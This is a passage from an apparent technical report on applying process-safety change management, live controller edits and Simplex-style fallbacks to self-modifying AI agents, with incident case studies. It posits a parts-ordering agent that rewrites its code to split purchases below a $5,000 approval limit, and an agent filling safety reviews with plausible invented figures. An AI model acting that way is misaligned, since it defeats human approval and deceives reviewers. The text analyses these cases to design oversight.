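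The 2016 edition also requires owners of safety systems that predate it to show that those systems are safe, but not to rebuild them to the new design rules. IEC reports that many people took such "grandfathering" to mean that they could leave old systems alone. Any change to an old SIS must meet the current standard, according to the safety consultant Angela Summers in Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates*.

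### Revisions of the US rules in 2025 and 2026

OSHA has not revised its MOC paragraph. An effort to modernize the whole rule began with an executive order in 2013 and had reached an informal stakeholder meeting by October 2022, according to OSHA's *Process Safety Management Rulemaking*. In 2025 the agency moved the project to its list of long-term actions, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025). The project was still on that list in the 2026 agenda, and Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* explains that OSHA expects no new action on such items for at least 12 months.

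The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule to protect people and the environment around a plant. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published on 24 February, proposed to undo much of a 2024 expansion of that rule and bring it closer to OSHA's. The proposed amendments do not address management of change. EPA would retain a related 2024 requirement to keep safety information up to date for processes in the rule's strictest category, as Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* notes. The amendments were still a proposal in August, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). Until EPA issues a final rule, the 2024 requirements stand, and companies must comply with most of them by 10 May 2027.

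### Why the reviewer could reject the delay on paper

The reviewer could tell from one equation, without an experiment, that a 10-second delay was too long only because the shutdown's designers had written down what it must do. IEC 61511 requires a safety requirements specification, which sets out what each safety function must achieve. Bratt counts 29 items that it must cover in the 2016 edition, up from 27. For the vessel, it would include the 14-bar trip pressure, the response time and the valve's required final state. Without these figures, the reviewer would have had no limit to compare with 17.15 bar. Keswick found specifications on real projects that omitted requirements or gave too little detail on how the program should behave.

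The programming language also helps. In the restricted languages that IEC 61511 covers, the delay is one value in a standard timer whose behavior the manufacturer has documented. In a general-purpose language, another part of the program could change the delay while the controller runs, or the timer could be an engineer's own code with an undiscovered bug. Keswick warns that custom functions can hide failures and recommends that companies forbid them.

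The rules for running the program serve the same purpose. Bratt explains that the 2016 edition requires every part of the program to run on every pass unless the manufacturer's safety manual supports an exception. This lets an analyst put a firm upper limit on the controller's response time.

The analyst must also be able to trace the program's inputs and outputs. Bratt notes that the specification now has to list the plant devices that belong to each safety function. Suppose the same timer also opens a vent. Using the list, the analyst can trace the timer to both valves and see that a longer delay would also postpone the venting. A program that mixes safety functions with ordinary ones is harder to trace. The 2016 edition therefore requires companies to treat the whole program as part of the SIS, and to show by assessment and test that the ordinary functions cannot interfere with the safety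 functions.

### What would replace these for an AI agent

The plant's agent for ordering spare parts has to ask a person before it spends more than $5,000. Suppose it rewrites its ordering code to compare prices, and the new code splits large orders among suppliers. A $12,000 order becomes three orders of $4,000, so the agent never asks. Whether this breaks the rule depends on whether the limit applies to each payment or each purchase. A developer who had written the requirement as carefully as a safety specification would have settled that beforehand.

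A reviewer could find this fault by reading the new code and following the amount from the original request to the payments. The fault would be harder to find if the agent had rewritten its whole program in a general-purpose language, as the Darwin Gödel Machine can. The developer could make the analysis manageable by limiting the agent to changing certain settings and combining functions that people had already approved. The spending check, the tool permissions and the log would be in separate code that the agent cannot write to. The drawback is that the agent could no longer make improvements that need a new function.

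Analyzing a weight update is much harder. If the developer fine-tunes the model on past orders that mostly went through without a question, an analyst can read those orders and predict that the agent will ask less often, but cannot calculate how much less. The calculation of peak pressure from a longer delay used a known rate of 0.25 bar per second, and no comparable figure is known for the weight update. The fine-tuning may also change the agent's behavior on other tasks, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Training only a small set of added weights makes the update easy to remove, but the update can still affect other tasks.

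| What the analyst relies on | Delay in the shutdown | Rewritten scaffold | Weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirement | Peak pressure of at most 15.5 bar | No purchase above $5,000 without a signature | The agent asks in at least 999 of 1,000 larger purchases |
| Limited language | One value in a standard timer | Approved settings and functions only | No equivalent; the developer has to test a trained copy |
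| Traceable inputs and outputs | List of devices for each function | Permissions and logs for each file and tool | No equivalent; separate code has to check the agent's actions |

Testing a trained copy changes the order of steps in MOC. Developers first make the change on a copy that controls nothing, then measure its effects and decide whether the copy may replace the running model. They can do this cheaply, whereas the owners of the Flixborough works could not have built a second plant to test the bypass. The results hold only for inputs similar to those tested, so they are weaker than a calculation that covers every pressure up to the vessel's limit. The method also requires a pause between making a change and putting it into effect. An agent that updates its weights continuously while it works has no such pause, and its developer could not analyze an update beforehand by any of these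 means.

The second premise therefore holds for a scaffold if the developer restricts what the agent can rewrite. In its original form, it does not hold for weights, and tests on a copy are only a partial substitute.

### When the analysis becomes a form to fill in

A company can produce all of these documents without having thought about the change. In its technical report, IEC acknowledges that project teams sometimes fall into a "checklist mentality" and tick off a list of documents without making sure the content is good. ABB describes engineers who carry out an impact analysis mainly because the company's procedure requires it. The size of the standard probably encourages this. Keswick counts more than 590 sub-clauses and bullet points to work through.

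IEC describes management systems as "living" systems that need continual upkeep to remain effective. This is sound advice, but it gives a company no way to notice that its system has decayed. The 2016 edition goes further by requiring periodic assessments during operation to check whether the plant still matches the assumptions in its design.

Keswick has a more specific remedy, which Timothy Kelly developed in 1998 for safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe. For each requirement, the assessor looks for an argument that the company has met it and evidence to support that argument. On an ordinary checklist, an engineer can answer "Is the response time adequate?" with a tick. Keswick's method requires an argument that the peak pressure stays below 15.5 bar, supported by the valve's measured closing time and the calculated flow through the plate, figures that an engineer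 who had not done the work would have to invent.

The method is slow at first because writing the checklist and its typical arguments takes several person-weeks. Later projects can reuse most of this work, which saves time but could turn the standard arguments themselves into boilerplate. Keswick's experience shows that poor analysis happens, but not how often, because it comes from an unstated number of projects at unnamed companies. Keswick also cautions that these faults did not necessarily lead to unsafe systems.

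An AI agent that documents its own changes would weaken this remedy. A tired engineer who skips the analysis tends to leave thin answers that a reviewer can spot, but a language model can fill every box with fluent arguments and plausible figures within seconds. The reviewer would therefore have to check the evidence independently, for example by tracing a payment through the new code or testing the trained copy on orders that the agent did not choose.

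## Changing a program while it runs

The third premise of the argument for applying MOC to AI is that a change can take effect without loss of protection, even while the system is running. Engineers routinely make live edits to ordinary controllers. For safety controllers, however, manufacturers advise against live edits unless they are necessary, and require other protection during them, because of what happens inside the controller.

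### From the workstation to the running program

In a full download, the controller stops, receives a complete new program, sets its variables to their starting values and starts again. A live edit replaces only part of the program and skips the restart. An engineer who wants to add a low-pressure alarm to the vessel's control program would go through roughly these steps:

1. The engineer edits a copy of the program on a workstation. The programming software compares the copy with its record of the last download to find the changes.
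2. The software compiles the changed parts, which means translating them into machine instructions.
3. The controller receives the new instructions and stores them in spare memory while it continues to run the old ones.
4. If the edit has made a block of variables larger, the controller moves the block to another part of its memory and copies the values across.
5. Between two passes, the controller switches to the new instructions.

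A small edit can skip the fourth step. CODESYS's *Command*, a manual page for programming software that many controller makers have adopted, describes a "fast online change" in which no variable moves. Some other edits, such as changing the configuration of the controller's tasks, cannot be made live and require a full download.

### What can go wrong at the switch

After a live edit, the new program continues a run that the old one began. *A Formal Study on Backward Compatible Dynamic Software Updates* (Shen and Bazzi, 2015) calls this a hybrid execution. Engineers can test each version from its start without ever testing a hybrid execution.

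A live edit can reset a timer that is partway through its count. For example, an engineer might replace the 2-second timer in the vessel's shutdown with a type that restarts only when the reading falls below 13.5 bar. According to Beckhoff's *Performing an Online Change*, changing a variable from one timer type to another blocks a live edit. Beckhoff suggests renaming the variable at the same time, so that the software removes the old timer and creates a new one. This allows the edit, but the new timer starts from zero. If the pressure has already been above 14 bar for 1.9 seconds, the valve gets its command after 3.9 seconds instead of 2. The peak pressure is then 14 + 0.25 × (3.9 + 2.6) = 15.63 bar, which is over the owner's limit of 15.5. This edit would have to coincide with a real emergency, which is unlikely, but an edit could easily interrupt a timer that runs for an hour.

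Moving a variable in memory causes a different fault. A pointer is a variable that holds another variable's memory address. If the program reads the vessel's pressure through a pointer and the edit moves the pressure to a new address, the pointer still holds the old address, where there may now be a temperature. CODESYS therefore tells programmers to set every pointer again on each pass. Beckhoff's *Attribute 'no_copy'* describes another remedy, which is to mark a variable so that the controller resets it when its block moves, instead of copying a value that is no longer valid.

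Start-up code is also a problem because a live edit does not run it. The manuals give the example of homing, in which a machine moves to a known position from which it measures later movements. If the new program needs a different home position, the machine will keep using the old one until somebody restarts it.

An output can also jump when the new version takes over. The vessel's control program may hold the feed valve 40 percent open partly because of a correction it has built up over the past hour. If the new version starts with that correction at zero, it may move the valve to 25 percent on its first pass, causing the pressure to drop.

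Downloading new logic to a safety controller can shut down the plant if the plant's present condition already counts as a trip under that logic, as an engineer explained in reply to Hassan in *Download for SIS*, a discussion on a forum for users of Emerson's controllers. For example, lowering the vessel's trip pressure from 14 bar to 11 while the vessel is at 11.2 would close the valve at once.

Some faults appear long after the edit. When a Schneider Electric controller restarts, it loads a stored program called the boot application. Schneider Electric's *Online Change* warns that the next restart will overwrite a live edit unless the engineer chooses to save it to the boot application. A power cut could therefore bring back the old program months later, when everyone believes the new one is running.

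### Running both versions at once

Engineers can find some of these faults by running the new program beside the old one before it controls anything. ABB's *System 800xA Engineering* (2014) describes one such method, Load Evaluate Go. The controller briefly halts the old program while the new one starts, then runs both on the plant's inputs, but only the old program drives the outputs. The new program takes over the values of variables that its programmers marked for retention and initializes the rest.

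A report lists the outputs on which the two programs differ. It might show that the old program holds the feed valve at 40 percent and the new one would move it to 25. If the differences are acceptable, the engineer presses Go and the new program takes control. The old program keeps running without controlling any outputs, so the engineer can return to it by pressing Revert. Pressing Accept deletes the old program. ABB's simpler method, Configure and Deploy, deletes the old program immediately, so the engineer cannot return to it.

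The comparison shows what command the new program would send to the valve, but not how the vessel would respond, because the command never reaches the valve. Running both programs also adds to the controller's load. ABB warns that major edits to a sequence can make the marker for its current step disappear or multiply. A cleaning sequence with separate steps for filling and draining the vessel could then do neither or both.

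### What makers require for safety controllers

Rockwell Automation's *Edit a Safety Application* allows live edits to safety logic but tells engineers to limit them to minor modifications, such as changing a set point or making a small addition to the logic. Only authorized and specially trained people may make these edits. They take on responsibility for safety while the change is in progress and must use another means of protection. They must document the authorization, impact analysis, execution, tests and revision. Before normal operation resumes, they must revalidate every part of the application that the impact analysis identifies as affected.

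A live edit to Rockwell's safety logic begins as a pending edit, which exists only on the workstation. When the engineer accepts it, it becomes a test edit, and the controller runs the new logic while keeping the old logic in memory. The engineer can then cancel the edit or assemble it into the program. However, the controller reads certain parameters only when it first runs an instruction, so a change to one of them has no effect until somebody switches the controller out of Run mode and back. Until then, the screen can show the new value while the shutdown logic still uses the old one.

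For two other product lines, Rockwell Automation's *Online Updates* warns that the system's safety integrity may be reduced during an update. Engineers must set up alternative safety measures before they begin and keep them in place until the update is finished. They must also turn a key switch on one of the controllers.

Siemens' *SIMATIC S7 F/FH Systems* (2020) separates changes that engineers can load during operation from those that require a restart or a processor stop. To accept a modified safety program, engineers back it up, compare it with the accepted version, inspect the differences on a printout, load it and test the function. Because the functional test comes after loading, a running plant relies on an untested shutdown until they finish the test. For another Siemens product, engineers can download a consistent safety program only when the controller is stopped, according to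 a manual passage that Towome (2019) quoted on the company's support forum.

Even watching a safety program closely can reduce protection. ABB's *SM560 module states description* describes a safety controller that leaves its safe state if an engineer uses the debugging functions, for example to force a value. The person and organization that activated this mode are then fully responsible for the process. The controller returns to safe operation only after a reboot or a power cycle.

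### The cost of two hours without protection

Disabling a protection to edit it raises the risk by a larger proportion when the protection is more reliable. Suppose a shutdown system faces one demand every ten years and fails on 1 demand in 100. Accidents then happen at a rate of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year. If an engineer disables the system for two hours to edit it, any demand in that time causes an accident. The chance of a demand in those two hours is 0.1 × 2 / 8,760, or about 0.0000228. About 44 such edits a year (0.001 / 0.0000228) would therefore double the risk.

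Forty-four edits take 88 hours, which is 1 percent of a year. A shutdown that fails on 1 percent of demands gives as much protection as a perfect one that is missing 1 percent of the time, so removing it for another 1 percent doubles the risk. In general:

edits that double the risk = probability of failure on demand × 8,760 / hours per edit

The proportional increase in risk from live edits doesn't depend on how often the shutdown is needed. A more reliable shutdown leaves room for fewer edits, because each hour without it removes more protection. The vessel's shutdown fails on 1 demand in 876, so disabling it for five two-hour edits a year would double the risk.

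A compensating measure multiplies the added risk by the probability that the measure itself fails. The table omits the small chance that the shutdown would have failed in those two hours anyway.

| Shutdown fails on | Protection during the edit | Added risk per edit | Edits a year that double the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 demand in 100 | None | 0.000023 | 44 |
| 1 demand in 100 | A measure that fails 1 time in 10 | 0.0000023 | About 440 |
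| 1 demand in 876 (the vessel) | None | 0.00002 | 5 |
| 1 demand in 876 (the vessel) | A measure that fails 1 time in 10 | 0.000002 | 50 |

The owner has to show that the measure fails at most 1 time in 10. The obvious measure for the vessel is an operator who watches a separate pressure gauge and closes a valve by hand. But in the worst case the pressure climbs from 10 bar to 16 in 24 seconds, which is probably too fast for a person to notice, decide and turn a valve. Partly closing another valve in the feed line beforehand could limit the rise to 0.05 bar per second, which would give the operator two minutes. The operator can't be the engineer making the edit.

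These figures hold only if the shutdown works again after the edit. If an edit leaves it disabled until the next annual test, the fault lasts half a year on average, and the expected number of accidents rises by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. That is about 2,200 times the increase from two unprotected hours. So if more than 1 edit in 2,200 leaves the shutdown disabled, mistakes add more risk than the time spent editing. Few engineers could claim an error rate that low without testing their work, so Rockwell has good reason to require them to revalidate the affected parts.

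### When is a live change valid?

Computer scientists have tried to define a correct live change for software in general. Gupta, Jalote and Barua gave an early definition in *A formal framework for on-line software version change* (1996). Under their definition, as restated in *An Event-based Formal Framework for Dynamic Software Update* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2015), a live change is valid if it leads to a reachable state of the new program in finite time. A program's state consists of the values of all its variables and its current place in the code. A state is reachable if the program could arrive at it after starting normally.

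For example, the vessel's old control program might have modes for start-up, normal operation and cleaning, while the new version has no cleaning mode. If the switch happens during cleaning, the new program may have no instruction that applies. It then stays in a mode it could never have entered, so the change is invalid. The same edit would be valid during normal operation.

Gupta and colleagues proved that validity is undecidable in general, meaning that no method can correctly determine, for every pair of program versions and every moment of switching, whether the change is valid. To see why, suppose the new version contains an arbitrary program, Q. The new version works normally if a flag is 0. If the flag is 1, it runs Q to the end and then sets the flag to 0. After a normal start the flag is always 0, so Q never runs. But if the old version leaves the flag at 1, the new version runs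 Q after the switch and gets back to a reachable state only if Q eventually stops. A method that could always determine validity could therefore determine whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists.

Despite this result, an engineer may still be able to prove that a particular edit is valid. Gupta and colleagues also gave conditions that guarantee validity for programs in a procedural language, in which the programmer writes steps for the computer to carry out. Some valid edits may not meet these conditions, so a company that relied on them would sometimes reject a good edit. As with impact analysis, the restricted languages used for safety programs make proving validity easier.

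Validity is also a poor guide to safety. The "finite time" it allows could be an hour, and the vessel can burst in 24 seconds. Hayden, Magill and colleagues criticize the definition as both too strict and too loose in *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates*. Their example is a file server whose new version limits the number of connections from one computer. An update that cuts off every user would be valid, but one that preserves existing connections may not be, because a computer already over the limit can stay connected indefinitely.

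Hayden and colleagues propose that programmers write down what must remain true for the program's users, no matter when the program switches versions. For example, a value stored in a database before the update must still be there afterwards. Their tool merges the old and new versions into one program that can switch at any permitted point, which existing checking software can then examine. The method found both deliberate and accidental mistakes, and took about four times as long as checking a single version. For the vessel, the requirement might be that the valve gets its command once the pressure has stayed above 14 bar for 2 seconds, even if the program switches versions during that time. The replaced timer would fail that check.

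Whether a live update is safe also depends on the state of things outside the program. In an example from An and colleagues, a client gets a security token from one version of a program, and an engineer then installs a version that cannot read it. The client's request never completes, although each version works correctly by itself. An and colleagues' solution is a monitor that permits the switch only when no token is outstanding, but such a moment may never come.

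### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University accepted that new software would contain mistakes and designed a system to tolerate them. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never adopted a proven improvement to its process because the technician who wrote the PLC programs had left and the last attempt to modify them had stopped production.

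Critical systems often run the same program on three computers and follow the majority, but this redundancy does not solve the problem of changing a running program. If engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it, so even a good upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new program has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

The Simplex architecture uses two controllers. A complex controller, which may be new and untrusted, normally runs the plant. A simple safety controller, which engineers have verified, is the backup. A decision module checks the plant's condition and switches to the safety controller before the complex one can cause harm. To replace a complex controller live, the system starts the new one, feeds it the plant's inputs, and monitors its outputs without using them. Once the outputs have settled, the system turns the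 old controller off and the new one on.

Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design with a computer that balanced an upside-down pendulum, and invited the audience to put bugs into the control program while it ran. They report that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. A second prototype with three computers withstood even malicious changes by someone with full control of one of them. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to semiconductor manufacturing equipment.

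The switch must happen while the system is in the recoverable region, the set of conditions from which the safety controller can still prevent an accident. If the vessel's safety controller only closes the feed valve, the closure takes 2.6 seconds, including the response time, and the pressure may rise by another 0.65 bar. The decision module must therefore make the switch by the time the pressure reaches 14.85 bar to keep it below the owner's limit of 15.5 bar.

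The vessel's 14-bar shutdown already does this for the ordinary control system. An engineer can edit the control program live because the shutdown is there to protect the vessel if the edit goes wrong. When the engineer edits the shutdown itself, it has no fallback unless the owner provides a compensating measure. The third premise therefore holds for a controller with a working fallback, but not for the fallback itself.

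### Neural networks that learn behind a fallback

Later researchers used Simplex for controllers that nobody can fully analyze. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey, describes a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, with a fixed roll and pull-up maneuver as its fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

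In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues went further and let a neural network's weights change while the system operated. Their main example is a simulated rover that drives to a target among obstacles. Its top speed is 0.8 meters per second and it brakes at 1.6 meters per second squared, so it needs up to 0.8² / (2 × 1.6) = 0.2 meters to stop. Adding a required clearance of 0.2 meters and 0.01 meters for sensor blind spots gives 0.41 meters. A fallback controller takes over if the network's next command would bring a rover at top speed within that distance of an obstacle. The fallback brakes, turns the rover in a safe direction and drives on slowly enough to remain safe. The network gets control back at 0.81 meters, and the gap between the two distances prevents constant switching.

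The network's weights change only while the fallback is in control. During that time the network still proposes commands, and a simulation calculates what each would have done. The training penalizes commands that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the network received about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested versions of the network without the fallback, from the same 1,000 starting points.

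| Result in 1,000 runs | Before updates | After 20,000 | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a command that would have triggered the fallback | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

The final network was better in every row, but partway through training it ran out of time more often than before. With the fallback in place, such a setback reduces performance but not safety. Nobody can calculate the effects of a weight update beforehand, but the safety argument doesn't depend on the new weights. It requires an accurate model of how the rover moves, sensors that show everything relevant, and a fallback that works.

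A second simulated system, an artificial pancreas, has a very limited fallback. The controller cannot remove insulin from a patient's body, so after too large a dose it can only turn off the pump. The decision module therefore has to catch an excessive dose before the pump delivers it.

### A safe state for an agent in mid-task

The developer of the plant's parts-ordering agent can usually avoid a live edit by letting the agent finish its current order, then restarting it with new code or weights. This makes the third premise easier to meet for many AI agents than for a refinery. But some agents work on one task for days or handle many at once, and a self-modifying agent may change its own scaffold in the middle of an order.

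Changing the agent's code in the middle of an order creates problems like those in a controller. Suppose the agent asks a supervisor to approve a $12,000 purchase, and new code takes over before the answer arrives. The old code matched each approval to an order number, but the new code matches it to a supplier, so it treats the supervisor's "yes" as approval for every order from that supplier. As with the security token, each version works by itself. The remedy is to switch only when no approval is outstanding.

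New weights have a similar effect. To save time, the software that runs a language model stores intermediate results computed from the text so far. These results are wrong for the new weights, much as an old address is wrong for a moved variable, so the software must recompute them. Even then, the new model continues from the old model's notes and half-finished plans, which it may interpret differently.

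Stopping the agent is not always safe either. If it has cancelled an order for a replacement transmitter but not yet placed the new one, a stop leaves the plant without the part. A better safe state would keep the agent from making new commitments and have ordinary code send a person a list of the open ones. The agent must also be unable to lift the stop by itself. Siemens warns that a stop set from an engineering workstation does not count as a safety condition, because a single button press can undo it. It tells maintenance workers to switch off the processor at the device.

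Using the agent's previous version as the fallback would help if the new version simply crashed, but nobody has verified the old version, and it may share the new one's faults. A Simplex-style fallback would be a short program that cancels open orders. Its recoverable region would be the orders that suppliers still let the plant cancel. Separate code would have to hold any irreversible action, such as paying for a custom-made valve, until a person approved it, just as the artificial pancreas has to catch an excessive dose before delivering it.

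Running the new version beside the old one is also less informative for an agent. Both versions can read the same emails while only the old version's orders go out. But once the new version proposes a different message to a supplier, nobody knows how the supplier would have replied. The rover's developers could simulate the result of a command the rover did not carry out, but simulating a supplier's reply would be guesswork.

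*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a design for checking the changes that AI agents propose to cloud computing systems. The design places a gate in front of each change, which the paper compares with Simplex. The gate can strictly enforce a procedure, such as a required number of approvals, but there is only some probability that the approvers have understood the change correctly. A gate that had to judge whether an order is sensible would have the same limitation, but the plain $5,000 spending check would not.

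While the developer edits that spending check, the agent runs without it, like the vessel during work on its shutdown. A compensating measure is easy to find here, because the plant's bank can refuse all payments above $5,000 until the work is over. The time without the check may also be very short. If each swap takes one second, it would take about 315,000 swaps a year to reach the 88 hours that double the risk for a check that fails 1 time in 100. But a swap that leaves the check broken does as much damage as it would in a plant, and it can go unnoticed until the agent next tries to overspend.

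## What incident records show about changed control software

If more than about 1 live edit in 2,200 leaves a shutdown disabled, these mistakes add more risk than the time spent editing. Accident investigators cannot say how often this happens because they see only the changes that ended badly, but they have reconstructed some of those changes almost minute by minute.

### The British study of 34 incidents

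HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet for people who design, make, install and use control systems, sorts 34 control-system incidents by the stage at which the main fault entered the system. HSE updated the references for this second edition but kept the incident analysis from the first edition of 1995. The shares below come from FMLink's trade report on the booklet, *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, and the counts are calculated from them. Commissioning is the stage at which engineers test a finished system on site and hand it over for use.

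| Stage of the primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

The title of a second trade report, *60% of control system accidents `are waiting to happen`*, refers to faults that were present before the system started to operate. Faults in specification and design account for 59 percent of the incidents, and faults in installation and commissioning bring the total to 65 percent. Preventing all of these faults would have avoided at most 22 of the 34 incidents. Changes after commissioning account for 7 of the remaining 12.

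HSE says the booklet is meant to raise awareness through case studies of incidents in which people could have prevented obvious defects, so it did not choose the cases as a statistical sample. HSE was probably less likely to include an accident with an obscure cause, such as a software fault that nobody could reproduce, because it would be a poor example for this purpose. The sample is also small. Even if HSE had picked the 34 cases at random from all such incidents, 7 out of 34 would be consistent with a true share from about 10 to 37 percent.

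The figure of one fifth that people quote from this study is therefore based on about seven incidents, all from before 1995. These are enough to show that changes after commissioning are a substantial source of accidents. Individual cases show more clearly how a change goes wrong.

### Bellingham: new records in a live database

Olympic Pipe Line Company moved fuel through about 400 miles of pipeline between refineries in northwest Washington State and Portland, Oregon. Controllers in Renton ran the pumps and valves through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, in which central computers collect readings from distant equipment and send it commands. One computer ran the pipeline, with an identical one as backup.

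On the afternoon of 10 June 1999, a pipeline's control system stopped responding just as a controller needed it to relieve a rise in pressure. A 16-inch pipe burst in Bellingham and released about 237,000 gallons of gasoline into a creek, where it later caught fire. Two ten-year-old boys and an 18-year-old man died. The sequence below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002).

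| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 3:00 | A system administrator starts adding records to the database of the computer that is running the pipeline. |
| About 3:10 | The error logs begin to show database errors. The administrator checks the new records, finds nothing wrong and leaves for about 15 minutes. |
| 3:17:43 | A controller ends one delivery in order to begin another. Pressure in the line rises, as it normally does. |
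| 3:18:58 | The computer fails to carry out the controller's command to start a second pump at Woodinville, which would have eased the pressure. |
| 3:19 to 3:21 | The interval between readings from the pipeline grows from 3 seconds to 30, and then to more than 400. |
| 3:24:53 | Bayview terminal shuts down without a command. As the pressure rises, its inlet valve begins to close. |
| About 3:28 | Pressure at the closing valve jumps from 215 pounds per square inch (psi), or 15 bar, to 1,494 psi, or 103 bar. The pipe bursts about 23 miles upstream. |
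| 3:44 to 3:48 | The main computer restarts, a supervisor deletes the new records, and readings return to normal. |
| 4:11 to 4:17 | The controller, unaware of the rupture, reopens the valve and restarts the pumps. |
| 4:29 to 4:34 | Leak-detection software issues an alert, and an employee on his way home reports a smell of gasoline. The controller closes valves to isolate the break. |
| 5:02 | The gasoline ignites. |

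The administrator normally worked as a pipeline controller and had no formal training on the SCADA software. The task may well have seemed routine to him. The new records would store pump vibration readings for later analysis and had no role in starting pumps or moving valves. The software allowed people to add records while it ran the pipeline, and Olympic's staff regularly tested changes on the live system.

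The NTSB named five causes, listing the database work last. A contractor had damaged the pipe during excavations in 1994, and Olympic had decided not to dig it up after inspections found anomalies there. The NTSB concluded that an undamaged pipe would probably have held, and that the controller could probably have prevented the surge if the computers had kept responding.

Earlier events at Bayview give the second conclusion some support. High pressure had closed the terminal's inlet valve 41 times since December 1998. Each time, the controllers kept the pressure at the damaged section below the level that later burst it. The highest reading at the valve was 1,339 psi, compared with about 1,500 on the day of the accident. But only one closure happened while the computers were failing, so the comparison depends on a single case.

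The cause of the slowdown is less certain, and NTSB says only that it "likely resulted" from the database work. The timing supports this, since the errors began minutes after the administrator entered the records and ended soon after the supervisor deleted them. The administrator also noticed a typing error in the records that he said had not been there when he created them. However, analysts from the operating company and the software's maker could not reproduce the slowdown, even after checking the program line by line and repeatedly adding faulty records. A log file covering the period was missing, and the controller and his supervisor would not discuss the accident with NTSB because of a criminal investigation.

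The most obvious missing MOC step was a test on a separate computer. NTSB recommended such a computer to all pipeline operators that use SCADA, and Olympic installed one after the accident. It is doubtful that off-line testing would have prevented this accident. NTSB says only that it "may" have exposed the errors, and analysts who later looked for the fault failed to trigger it.

Telling the controllers would have been a simpler precaution. The NTSB notes that if the controller had heard about the errors at 3:10, he might have acted differently before switching deliveries. Olympic could also have sent someone to Woodinville, which was unattended, to start the pump by hand during the work. This compensating measure would have worked whatever the fault in the database was.

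The backup computer guarded against hardware failure but offered no such protection, because it automatically copied every change made to the main computer's database, including the new records. The NTSB points out that the result would have been the same if the administrator had worked on the backup. All the operators also shared one login, which let them take any amount of computing capacity away from the program that ran the pipeline.

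### The relief valve at Bayview

Olympic's staff had mishandled another change at Bayview six months earlier. The manufacturer had set a relief valve there, which was meant to open when the pressure got too high, to open at 100 psi, far below what Olympic had ordered. Staff discovered this when they tried to restart the pipeline after connecting the new terminal. Without consulting the valve's documentation, they replaced a spring in the pilot, the small device that triggers the valve, and raised the setting to 700 psi. The new spring was identical to the old one, and at the higher setting it was compressed so tightly that the valve could not open reliably.

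The mechanic tested the relief valve's pilot several times and reported that it worked. These tests showed that the pilot moved, but not that the valve would open. In the NTSB's later tests, the valve stayed shut at almost 800 psi. Nobody at Olympic systematically investigated why the inlet valve kept closing when the relief valve should have made that unnecessary.

### Hatch: an update on the business network

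On 7 March 2008, an engineer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia installed a software update on a business-network computer that monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems. Krebs (2008) reported in the Washington Post article *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* that the update was supposed to synchronize data between the two systems. When the computer restarted, it also reset the data on the control system.

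Unit 2 was at full power when it shut down automatically at 2:46 p.m., after losing its feedwater, the supply that replaces the water boiling off in the reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) gives the water levels relative to a reference mark.

| Water level | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 inches above the mark | The reactor shut down automatically. |
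| 35 inches below | Two backup systems began pumping in water. |
| About 60 inches below | The level reached its lowest point and then recovered. |
| About 150 inches below | This is the top of the nuclear fuel, so roughly 90 inches of water still covered it. |

One backup system's flow oscillated until operators took manual control, and all the other systems worked as required. The unit was shut down for 48 hours.

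The two accounts differ on whether the water level actually fell. According to Krebs, the safety systems misread missing data as a drop in the cooling water, which would make it a false alarm. NRC's report describes a real loss of feedwater and a fall in the water level. Both could be right if the reset first caused the control system to cut off the feedwater, though neither account describes that step. The difference matters because a false alarm stops production for two days, whereas an office computer that can cut off a reactor's feedwater is a hazard.

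The missing MOC step was an impact analysis that traced the computer's connections. Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, had already found while investigating security weaknesses that some computers on the two networks could communicate in both directions, but it had not yet corrected this. The engineer did not know that the software synchronized data across the networks, or that restarting one computer would reset the other. A review would only have needed to put the engineer in touch with the people who knew about the connection. After the shutdown, the plant physically removed the network connections between the affected servers.

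### Bayer CropScience: a restart with unfinished checks

Everyone at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, knew that the company had recently upgraded the distributed control system, the network of controllers and operator screens that ran a production unit. The unit then had to be restarted after a long maintenance period. According to Safety News Alert's *Pressure on production factored into fatal explosion*, the company was under pressure to resume production and began the startup before completing the equipment checks, computer calibration and pre-startup safety review.

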